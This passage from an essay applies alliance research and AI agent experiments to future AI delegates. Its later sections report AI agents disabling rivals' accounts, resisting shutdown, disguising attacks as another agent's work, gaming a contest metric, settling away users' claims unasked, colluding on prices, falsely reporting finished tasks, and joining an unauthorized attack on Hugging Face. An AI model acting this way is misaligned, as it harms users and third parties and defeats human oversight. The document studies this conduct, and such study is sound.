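Overall, attackers strike 4.7 per cent of states with pacts and 1.5 per cent of states without them, even though each pact halves the risk of attack for the state that has it.

Comparing the same state before and after it signs an alliance does not remove the problem, because the danger may already have been rising. Kenwick and colleagues tried to correct for this but acknowledged that they had not fully succeeded and so could not infer cause. Researchers can also model the decision to ally and the chance of conflict together. In at least one analysis of this kind, the effect disappeared, and alliances neither deterred nor provoked aggression.

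The best way to find out how alliances affect war would be to assign allies at random, which researchers can do with software agents but not with states.

### How often allies keep their word

Deterrence depends on whether a challenger believes that allies will fight. The first statistical estimates, in the 1980s, suggested that a challenger should doubt it, since states joined their allies' wars only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell argued in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) that this figure counted many states as breaking promises they had not made. Many treaties apply only to particular enemies, regions or kinds of attack, and some promise only consultation or neutrality.

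The United States limited its obligations in the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to cases of communist aggression, so the treaty did not require it to defend Pakistan against India in 1971. Researchers who ignored this limit would count the case as a broken promise. When Leeds, Long and Mitchell counted only the wars in which a treaty's terms applied, the share of commitments that states honoured rose to 74.5 per cent.

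Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the period to 2003 in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) and found a lower fulfillment rate of 50 per cent.

| Estimate | Period | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Early studies, any ally at war | 1816–1965 | About 25% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell, where the terms applied | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all kinds of pact | 1816–2003 | 50% |
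| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41% |

In *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Storm (2023) counted 59 tests of defence pacts in these data before 1945 and 43 afterwards. She also cited a rate of 13.95 per cent for pacts honoured, which matches six of the later 43. Allies honoured their pacts in 41 per cent of all 102 tests, or 42, so they must have done so in 36 of the earlier 59, or 61 per cent.

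Storm doubted that allies had become so unreliable. In these data, an ally counts as keeping its promise only if it enters the war, which means losing at least 100 soldiers in battle or sending at least 1,000 troops. Weapons, bases, warnings and shows of force do not count. By this standard, the United States honoured none of its commitments between 1945 and 2003, but it faced only five tests. Two came from the Football War of 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador, both American allies, so defending one would have meant fighting the other. Another was the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, in which American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys but did not join the fighting.

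How researchers count large alliances also affects the rate. Suppose ten pacts have two members each and one has 21, and an attacker strikes one member of each pact. The allies honour every small pact, but none honours the large one. The rate is then 91 per cent if researchers count pacts (ten of 11), but 33 per cent if they count allies (ten of 30).

Chiba, Johnson and Leeds used both methods in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025). They estimated that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two centuries. Reliability was lower after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but they attributed this to a few closely related cases. That is too little evidence to show that large pacts are inherently unreliable, though it fits the game-theory models in which each member of a large group leaves the fighting to others.

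This research has two limits when applied to delegates. First, it covers only interstate wars with at least 500 battle deaths within a year. NATO has invoked its mutual-defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and these data exclude that case because the attacker was not a state. Such definitions would also exclude most attacks by one delegate on another. Second, governments may keep promises for reasons that delegates would not share, such as fear of voters. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* gives the comparison some support, because it attributes reliability to the strategic situation and to opportunities for backing out, rather than to domestic institutions. Delegates would face both, although binding commitments in code could remove many of the opportunities.

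### Challengers avoid the firmest pacts

The rates also come from an unrepresentative set of alliances, because a challenger that expects an ally to fight may never attack. Suppose allies would honour 100 firm pacts 90 per cent of the time and 100 weak ones 30 per cent of the time, for an average of 60 per cent. If challengers attack two states with firm pacts and 20 with weak ones, allies will honour about eight of the 22 pacts, and a researcher will report a rate of about 35 per cent.

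Storm's figures suggest that this problem has grown. Wars tested 53 per cent of defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944, but only 19 per cent of those active between 1945 and 2003. NATO is missing from the later tests, perhaps because it deterred the war that would have tested it. However, that explanation can make any untested alliance look reliable, even one whose members nobody wanted to attack.

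An alliance's reliability affects both whether a dispute starts and how serious it becomes. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* examines disputes that challengers began against members of defensive alliances, using recent shifts in military strength as a proxy for changes in how reliable each alliance looked. Less reliable alliances deterred fewer disputes, but the disputes that did occur were less likely to escalate. One plausible reason is that a state unsure of its ally gives way sooner, while a challenger willing to confront a firm alliance is unusually determined. Delegates with unbreakable pacts might therefore have fewer disputes, each more likely to become serious.

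### Who joins a war once it has begun

According to Peace Science Digest, John Vasquez and Ashlea Rundlett studied wars between states from 1816 to 2007, of which 55 involved only two states and 35 involved more. They concluded that alliances are close to a necessary condition for a war to spread beyond two states. This does not mean that an alliance usually spreads a war. To estimate how often one does, researchers also have to count the allies that stayed out of the war.

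Jesse Johnson's *Alliance treaty obligations and war intervention* (2016) covers all states' decisions about whether to join 95 wars, including the states that stayed out. After allowing for other influences, he found that different treaty obligations affected these decisions in the ways that theories of deterrence assume. This is the most direct statistical evidence that formal promises help determine who enters a war. It cannot entirely rule out that states make promises to those they would have helped anyway, although Johnson controlled for some unmeasured factors.

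The 90 wars in the Vasquez and Rundlett study allow a rough estimate of *R*, the average number of other states that each participant brings into a war. Suppose every war began with two states, and the number of others each participant brought in independently followed a Poisson distribution. The chance that neither of the first two brought in anyone would then be e^(−2*R*). Since 61 per cent of the wars involved only two states, *R* would be about 0.25, far below the level of 1 at which wars can spread without limit. The average war would involve 2.7 states.

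The same calculation implies that only about one war in 9,000 would involve 13 or more states. Yet both world wars, in a sample of only 90 wars, involved that many. The assumption that each participant brings in others independently, at the same average rate, must be badly wrong. Either some states bring in many more allies than others do, or allies' decisions depend on one another, or both.

Past wars may also understate how many allies would join a future one, because attackers choose when to fight. In Ruggiero's analysis, a potential attacker considers who will join each side before deciding whether to fight. His estimates suggest that China is becoming less willing to go to war over Taiwan, because the United States has become more likely to oppose it and Russia less likely to help it. If attackers generally reason this way, the wars that would have drawn in the most defenders were the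 least likely to happen.

### American allies and American wars

Statistics on which states join a war do not show whether allies dragged them in, since a state may have wanted to fight anyway. To judge that, researchers have to examine each conflict and ask what the state would have done without its alliance.

In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley found only five episodes since 1945 in which alliances might have drawn the United States into a conflict: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He considered even these doubtful, because the United States had other reasons to act. He argued that the country avoids unwanted wars by writing loopholes into its treaties, sidestepping burdensome commitments, keeping many allies whose demands conflict, and using its alliances to restrain their members.

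The wording of the treaties supports the point about loopholes. Most American bilateral defence pacts require each party only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", without saying how, when or on what scale. This wording is also consistent with Kim's argument that states are rarely entrapped because they draft their promises carefully.

Some broader evidence also suggests that defence pacts that included a major power restrained their members more than other defence pacts did, particularly during the Cold War. A strong protector may be able to hold its allies back because they cannot easily replace it.

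Beckley's count is evidence about a superpower that can survive the loss of almost any ally. It provides little evidence about states in a position like Germany's in 1914, when its partner was Austria-Hungary, or about weak allies that suffer when their protector starts a war. Among AI delegates, the closest match to such a superpower would be a dominant delegate that has many small clients and can decide case by case what its promises require.

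## Experiments with AI agents in alliance games and war games

Researchers can replay a game among AI agents hundreds of times and change one rule at a time, which they cannot do with the alliances of 1914. Most recent experiments use language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. The experimenter describes a situation in a written prompt and gives each model the role of a player or a government. The model replies with a decision and often its reasons.

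### Diplomacy and promises that do not bind

The board game Diplomacy resembles the world of balance-of-power theory more closely than most games. Seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended place fails unless another unit supports it. A unit can support another player's attack, which is the main way allies help each other.

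Between turns the players talk in private and can promise anything. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, so a player discovers a betrayal too late to respond that turn. If one player grows very strong, the others have a reason to ally against that player. But only one player can win outright, so successful allies must expect to become rivals.

In 2020, before language models could play alliance games, Edward Hughes and colleagues showed that forming an alliance in a game with many players can itself be a dilemma, because two players may gain by combining against a third while each is tempted to let the other down. Agents that learned by trial and error failed to form alliances until the researchers let them sign contracts that the game enforced. In 2022 Meta's Cicero combined a language model that wrote messages with a system that planned moves. It ranked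 in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game in an online Diplomacy league.

An AI agent can win at Diplomacy without negotiating. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model that beat Cicero in a version of the game without messages, using 1.5 per cent as much training data as Cicero. To learn about alliances, researchers have to compare how agents play with and without messages.

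*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for six models in a four-agent version of the game. It recorded how many supply centres each model held at the end and how often the model's orders to support another player's units succeeded.

| Model | Centres without talks | Centres with talks | Support for others succeeded, without talks | Support for others succeeded, with talks |
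|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 25% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 0% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 0% | 0% |

Talking helped four of the six models support other players successfully, so it made some joint action possible. But o1 and o1-preview, which gave ordinary orders most reliably, did worse when players could talk. Yao and colleagues suggested that negotiation had disrupted their planning. Alternatively, talking may have let the other players combine against whoever was ahead, as balance-of-power theory would predict. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

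The models also played worse as the number of agents rose from two to five, with fewer successful attacks and smaller gains. They made more mistakes in a more complicated game, so the drop in successful attacks does not show that a world of many powers is more peaceful. All of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what current models would do.

In a set of 1,864 messages from six-agent games, other players accepted about 67 per cent of o1's proposals but 37 per cent of GPT-4o's. The model o1 sent roughly nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku sent slightly more hostile messages than peaceful ones. Yao and colleagues observed that most models followed simple patterns and did not adapt when a partner betrayed them or a new alliance appeared. However, their six measures of negotiation do not include how many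 promises a model kept.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from a large collection of online games between humans. All eight were positively correlated with gaining supply centres in the same game year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, followed by building rapport, at 0.20. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in gains.

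Eventual winners also used these tactics more than losers who held the same number of centres. They may have won because they talked more, or they may have been keener players. Li and colleagues found that language models negotiate differently from people, and that training them on human games made their tactics more human. A delegate trained this way might be easier for people to deal with, but the study measured similarity in how the models talk, which does not show that the delegate would be a more loyal ally.

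### Coalitions that hold together

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether language models can form groups that no member would choose to leave. Six agents, two each from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families, had to sort themselves into teams to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round one agent could change teams, and a run ended when no agent would choose to move or after 30 rounds.

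There are several ways to define stability in such a game:

- A division into teams is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another existing team or work alone.
- It is individually stable if no agent can move to its own benefit without making a member of the team it joins worse off.
- It is core-stable if no group of agents could leave together and all be better off.

Guo and colleagues measured Nash stability. They ran 400 trials for each of six ways of choosing teams, 2,400 in all.

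| How agents chose their teams | Nash-stable results |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3% |
| Model asked directly for its preference | 41.8% |
| Fixed rule of joining whichever team pays most at once | 52.1% |
| Model asked to reason step by step | 58.4% |
| Several lines of reasoning, followed by a vote | 62.7% |
| Model told to compare skills, gaps, results and coordination costs | 73.2% |

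The same models produced stable teams 42 or 73 per cent of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt. The main reason seems to be how consistently the models answered. When asked directly for a preference, they gave the same answer to a repeated question 64 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent under the most detailed prompt. Agents that change their minds at random will not form stable teams, even if their interests are compatible.

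Teams of only Claude or only GPT-4 agents were stable more often (81 and 79 per cent) than mixed teams, but mixed teams answered more questions correctly. Delegates built on one model might similarly stay together more easily but be less capable as a group.

The payoffs make these rates harder to interpret. A team's value is the average of its highest scores in each of the three skills, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × *k*^1.3, where *k* is the number of members. The members share that value equally. With Guo and colleagues' reported skill scores, each agent would get between 0.51 and 0.57 by working alone, less than 0.20 in any pair, and even less in a larger team. By this formula, all six agents should have worked alone. But the researchers tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so a stable result shows that the agents were content with their teams, not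 that the teams were worth joining.

The game also leaves out the main reason states form alliances, which is to counter an aggressor. An agent's payoff depends only on who is in its own team, so no team can threaten another. Stability in this game is therefore quite different from stability in Niou and Ordeshook's models, where a coalition can eliminate an outsider. Guo and colleagues expected stability to fall as the number of agents grows, and suggested that populations above about 15 agents might need to form groups of groups.

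In other experiments, a coalition's members are fixed and negotiate only its terms. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) had models representing three Flemish parties negotiate a government programme. They first trained each model on its party's manifesto, because ordinary language models tend to be too agreeable to hold a partisan line. In early tests, the model that drafted the agreement favoured moderate parties when it had no party training, even though its prompt stated each party's bargaining power. Three runs produced the same ranking of the parties' influence, but they could not test whether the coalition would hold, because no party could leave or switch partners.

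### War games without active allies

It is easier to test whether three agents are more warlike than two. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had agents choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. With two agents, the best outcome for each is to attack while the other does nothing. The second best is that neither attacks, the third is that both attack, and the worst is to do nothing while the other attacks. Any attack ends the game. Four models each played 20 games of every version, for a total of 80 games per version.

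| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 65% |
| Three agents, length unknown | 81.3% |
| Two agents told that there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents who can send public messages, length unknown | 42.5% |

Having one more agent that could start a war explains most of the three-agent result, so the result supports Waltz less than it appears to. If 35 per cent of two-agent games stay peaceful and the agents decide independently, each holds back with a probability of about 0.59. Three such agents would all hold back in only 21 per cent of games, so 79 per cent would end in war even if no agent became more aggressive. The agents' stated reasons shifted towards vulnerability and preemption when a third was present, but the war rate alone gives little evidence that this changed their behaviour.

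More important, an attack ended the game at once, so nobody could help the victim or punish the attacker. Deutsch and Singer's case for many powers, and most of the case for alliances, depends on what third parties do. Chupilkin suggests studying alliance commitments in later experiments.

Agents could read each other's messages only in the round after they were sent, and about 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first round. Reassuring messages therefore cannot explain why so many agents held back in that round. The agents may have been more patient because they expected to talk, or the mention of messages in the prompt may have suggested cooperation.

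Other experiments examine how far a model will escalate. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country making the decision and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. An ally would find it hard to rely on a delegate whose response to the same crisis could vary each time. The results concern escalation in general, because the scenarios leave out present-day alliances so that researchers can swap one country for another.

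In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 crisis games between two nuclear-armed states. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models, but won three-quarters of its games with a known deadline.

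Some of this aggression comes from the rules. Each turn, the side that has escalated further gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. In one scenario, the prompt also stated that the side striking first would probably survive and dominate. A game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini in that scenario reached all-out nuclear war within five turns. Jervis thought this kind of scenario was the most dangerous, but the models did not have to judge whether striking first was an advantage, because that information was already in the prompt.

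### Escalation for an ally

Few war games require an agent to decide whether to fight for an ally. This decision differs from escalating its own quarrel because the agent has to weigh how much the ally matters to it, what it has promised the ally, and whether someone else might help instead.

In one of Payne's scenarios, the alliance leadership test, two rivals dispute a territory while three allied nations watch. The allies have warned that they will reconsider their commitments if their leader backs down. They never act, so the scenario tests whether concern for reputation makes a leader more aggressive, which is one way an alliance can entangle a state.

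The three games that Payne reports from this scenario ended very differently. The game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against major cities, and the one between Claude and GPT-5.2 to a nuclear attack on a military base. Two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one side was slowly losing territory. Its stated aim was to "preserve alliance credibility while avoiding a conventional fight on the opponent's terms". The models therefore showed both recklessness and restraint with the same allies watching. Three games are very few, but time pressure seems to have affected GPT-5.2 more than the allies did, since it escalated much less in this scenario than in those with deadlines.

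In an earlier benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios, 100 of them about alliances. In each alliance scenario, the model chose whether a state should balance against a rising power or take one alternative that balance-of-power theorists discuss, such as joining that power, leaving other states to balance against it, or seeking more power for itself. The models differed in all four areas of the benchmark, most clearly on escalation and intervention.

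The benchmark measures what a model recommends when buck-passing is one of two options. It does not show whether a group of models would leave a victim undefended, because the test includes no other agents who could take on the defense or refuse it. A model might also recommend balancing in a written scenario but wait for others to act in a game where it has to give something up to help. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which compares models with human players in a crisis over Taiwan, allies likewise appear in the American player's list of options, which includes pressing them to limit trade with China and holding military exercises with them.

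In the most elaborate war game about an alliance, the threat comes from one of its own members. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about American attempts to acquire Greenland. All eight models became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination reduced escalation to close to its usual level. The United States acquired the island peacefully in only 1.9 per cent of games.

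Adl and Williams based the game on a theory of buck-passing. Most members of an alliance may want to stop the strongest from bullying a weaker one, but each would prefer that another member confront the strongest. In their theoretical model, joint resistance becomes worthwhile once the number of willing members passes a tipping point. In the simulation, however, a single player represents NATO, so its members cannot wait for one another to act. The experiment can show how AI models respond to coercion within an alliance, but not whether 30 separate allies would organise a response.

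The role that allies play in each experiment limits what it can reveal.

| Experiment | Agents making decisions | What allies can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin | Two or three | There are none |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | One | The scenarios leave out present-day alliances |
| Payne | Two | Watch, in one scenario |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2025 | One | Appear in a written choice |
| Adl and Williams | Six | Act, but NATO is a single player |
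| Yao and colleagues, Diplomacy | Two to six | Promise, help and betray |

### From games to delegates

Some results carry over to AI delegates better than others. How often a model attacks in a game depends heavily on what the game rewards. Diplomacy has one outright winner and Payne's crises end with one side defeated, whereas most people would want a delegate to keep them safe and would not care whether it finished ahead of eight billion others. Rewarding survival might make agents much more cautious, or less cautious if they believed that only a first strike could save them. Removing the scoring would not guarantee peace either, since agents have sabotaged one another on shared computers where nobody had set up a contest.

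The effect of a change within one game is more informative than the overall level of violence. Deadlines, detailed instructions and the prospect of talking each changed how the same models behaved. Delegates built on similar models might therefore behave peacefully for years, then change quickly when their circumstances change. Researchers who tested them only without time pressure would miss this, as they would have with GPT-5.2.

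Small changes in wording can also affect what models choose. In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. Principals would describe their fears to their delegates in different ways, so two people with the same model and problem might get different advice about war.

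Language models' training data also includes a great deal of writing about the situations in these games. Diplomacy uses the map of Europe before 1914, Payne's two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and the Greenland game follows recent news. When a model reasons about credibility or preemption, it may be working out what to do or repeating what strategists have written. All 80 of Chupilkin's games with a known last round ended in war, after fewer than two peaceful rounds on average. The models may have been repeating the textbook argument that players should attack at once in such a game, because nobody can punish an attack in the last round, so nobody has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

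In response to a similar objection, Payne pointed out that the three models behaved very differently despite receiving the same historical cues. This shows that the cues did not dictate the results, but not how the models would behave in an unprecedented conflict, such as a war among billions of delegates.

The small number of players is the hardest limitation to overcome. None of these experiments had more than seven, so each agent could keep track of all the others, and its own choice often affected the outcome. The experiments therefore did not cover very large populations, where buck-passing is most likely.

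### Testing chain-ganging and buck-passing

None of these experiments isolates chain-ganging or buck-passing. To do so, researchers would have to vary an agent's dependence on its ally, or the number of agents able to help a victim, while keeping everything else the same.

A test of chain-ganging needs at least three agents: one that decides whether to fight, its ally and an enemy. In a randomly chosen half of the games, the ally's defeat would leave the first agent too weak to survive, while in the rest the first agent would be safe alone. The ally sometimes starts a fight over something the first agent does not value. If the first agent joins these fights much more often when its survival depends on the ally, it is chain-ganging. Varying how easy it is to attack would also test Christensen and Snyder's theory.

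Researchers would test buck-passing by varying the number of possible rescuers. If the loss from acting is a tenth of the benefit, the volunteer's dilemma predicts that each rescuer will act 90 per cent of the time with two rescuers and 68 per cent with three. Eighty games of each version, the number Chupilkin ran, would be enough to distinguish these rates.

Researchers could then compare ten copies of one model with ten different models, to see whether the copies all help or all wait. They could disguise the setting, for example as a dispute among warehouses or farms, to make it harder for the models to recognise a textbook problem. They could also word the prompt in several ways to see whether the result depends on the phrasing.

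## Conflict and joint action among AI agents on shared computer systems

AI agents have come into conflict during ordinary work as well as in games. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Mythos 5 describes how copies of the model, each working on mathematics problems, sometimes accidentally started up in the same working directory. They had to share files and a usage limit, and although nobody had asked them to compete, many shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some mistakenly thought an automatic safety filter was stopping them.

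Two months later, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported experiments in which researchers deliberately produced a similar conflict hundreds of times.

### Three copies with incompatible assignments

Each episode involved three copies of one Claude model and a Python program running on a shared machine. The researchers told one copy to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. They had administrator access and up to four hours per episode. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model.

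Only one of the three agents could succeed, so their interests conflicted, but none had been told to harm the others. Every model tested soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing it. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised hostile code as another agent's work. Administrator access made this worse by creating the kind of first-strike advantage that worried Jervis, since an agent that locked out its rivals could then work undisturbed. One Mythos Preview agent saw that revoking the others' access might harm real colleagues, but weighed that risk against an "infinite deploy war" that would leave the system unusable.

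The disguised code also matters for alliances, because an attacker that could make its attack look like someone else's might turn the victim's allies against an innocent party.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Ending | What happened | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Truce | All the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way | 98% of episodes with Mythos 5 |
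| Force | One agent locked the others out | Together with no settlement, most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up | At most 2% with Mythos 5 |
| No settlement | The conflict was still going on after four hours | Dozens of episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |

Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. For Mythos 5, 98 per cent is about 118 of 120 episodes.

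In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counted these episodes as truces, so the truce figure for Mythos 5 does not show that its agents almost always avoided force. Agents that were locked out could do little to make the winner relent, so peace depended on the winner's restraint. It also helped that a lockout is easy to undo, unlike destroying another agent's computers or killing its principal. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and may turn to force sooner.

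None of the four endings has two agents allied against the third, though balance-of-power theory might lead us to expect that among three equals. A likely reason is that any one agent could disable both of the others without help, whereas a state without a majority in Niou and Ordeshook's models needs partners. If delegates could disable one another this easily, allies would be of little use in an attack, and would help in defence only if they could restore a victim's access afterwards.

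The agents that made peace usually did so after realising that the others had conflicting instructions, not hostile intentions. Many then apologised in notes attached to their code, removed their malicious programs and asked for a human to step in. Delegates with no government above them would have nobody to ask. They would also need to check that a former enemy had really removed its weapons, because an agent's report may be wrong. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of AI agents carried out in February 2026, describes several cases in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not.

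### A contest in place of a fight

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest. They compared how well the program performed in each language, and the winner took over the code. In the episode that Anthropic describes, the agent assigned to Rust proposed an objective test, expecting Rust to win. The agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour its side, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up their assignments.

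A contest suits a dispute like this because the agents could not split the prize. In Gallop's model, that makes it harder to find a compromise that everyone prefers to war. The agents avoided having to find such a compromise by agreeing beforehand on a test to decide the winner. But the choice of test largely determined who would win, so an agent that was better at proposing rules could gain what it might otherwise have fought for.

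The losing agents also gave up claims that belonged to their users. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, points out that two of the three users would not have got what they asked for, and that the agents settled this among themselves. In a society of delegates, a principal might learn only afterwards that their delegate had kept the peace by conceding their claim. A principal who objected could order the delegate to break the agreement, but other delegates would then have less reason to trust the next agreement.

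The commentary recommends limits that agents cannot rewrite: caps on the resources they use, narrow access rights, rules for stopping and consulting a human, and an independent check on whether the work meets the user's request. All of these require someone with power over every agent involved, and a title alone does not give anyone that power. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Naming one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take its orders made little difference, which the commentary attributes to that agent's inability to cancel work or control budgets.

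The researchers arranged the conflict over languages and supplied the administrator access, so the experiment provides evidence of how such fights develop but not how often they begin. Every run also used three copies of the same model. Mythos 5 agents may predict each other more easily than they predict agents from other companies, which would make truces less common in a mixed population.

### Copies that choose alike

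If allies that are copies of one model all make the same choice, a long run of small quarrels can give way to a sudden general war. Anthropic found several signs that copies do make similar choices. When 30 agents built on one model started work at the same moment, 18 gave their working version of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was asked to make something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program.

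The names give a rough measure of how similar the agents were. Two of the 30 agents picked at random have at least a 35 per cent chance of having chosen the same name, far higher than if each had chosen independently from so many possible names. But 12 agents did not choose the most common name, so the copies were not interchangeable.

The result closest to war comes from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Anthropic's agents, which could talk to one another, settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, reducing everyone's rewards. Suppose each of five agents defects in one round out of ten. All five would defect together once in 100,000 rounds if they decided independently, but once in ten rounds if they always chose alike.

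But the agents may have defected simultaneously because they persuaded one another to, or because each reached the same conclusion from the same incentives, as agents built on different models might also have done. The story titles are better evidence that the shared model matters, because agents in one run could hardly have copied from agents in another.

Making the same choice also affects whether anyone attempts a rescue. In the earlier example of a volunteer's dilemma with ten players, the chance that nobody acts is 8 per cent. If the players were copies that each acted just as often but always made the same choice, that chance would be 77 per cent. Copies that understood this would have a good reason to act, since each could expect the others to do the same. It is unknown whether existing models reason this way when a rescue requires a sacrifice.

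Agents that all behave the same way can cause serious damage without any hostility. In one run of an experiment on a system with limited capacity, agents that had no other way to coordinate each tried to protect their place in the queue by setting up programs to request a turn 30 times a second. This made the queue nearly useless. The agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests.

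Agents that make similar choices may still have different goals. In the conflict over languages, three copies of one model attacked one another because they had different instructions and responded to them in the same way. So even if many delegates descend from a few common models, as Krier expects, they will not necessarily be allies.

Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more than its test agents did, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes two ways their misbehaviour could still coincide. It can spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment can set off many agents at once. Cutting communication between agents would help against spread but not against a shared trigger, which could start fights even among agents with no ties to one another.

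### Sellers who stop competing

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs sold goods, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

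Eight sellers who set the same price behave much like a single seller. Similarly, many delegates could form a bloc without a pact or secret messages, as long as they could see what the others were doing. The number of delegates would then greatly overstate the number of independent actors.

Matching prices are harder to interpret than explicit agreements. Sellers that compete fiercely also end up charging equal prices, though close to cost, and copies of one model might choose the same price from the same information even if they ignored each other. Anthropic judged that its agents were colluding. Giving the sellers different models and different costs would help separate matching that came from watching rivals from matching that came from similar reasoning.

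A price agreement is also easier to keep than a promise not to attack. A seller who is undercut loses some sales and can cut its own price in the next round, but a delegate hit by a successful first strike may be unable to respond. The restraint these agents showed as sellers therefore may not carry over to war.

### What a group adds

Formal models of coalitions usually add up their members' strength. One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that this is about right for some kinds of work. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents that shared a forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source projects, while agents working separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its findings were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the group and the separate agents found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of processing.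 Only 12 flaws were found by both, so a coalition may still notice things that its members would miss alone.

Groups of AI agents can fail to use facts that only one member knows. Anthropic gave four agents a decision in which the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A coalition of delegates could similarly believe a false report of an attack if only one member had evidence against it.

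An ally might also lie about who attacked it. In a related test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. The agents could catch the liar only because the scouts' reports overlapped, so a delegate that relied on one ally for news of a distant quarrel would have no other report to check it against.

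### Joining an attack that others began

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately communicated with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack, most of them joining after others had started. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they thought it would help a shared project and were generally inclined to help their peers. Anderson quotes one agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

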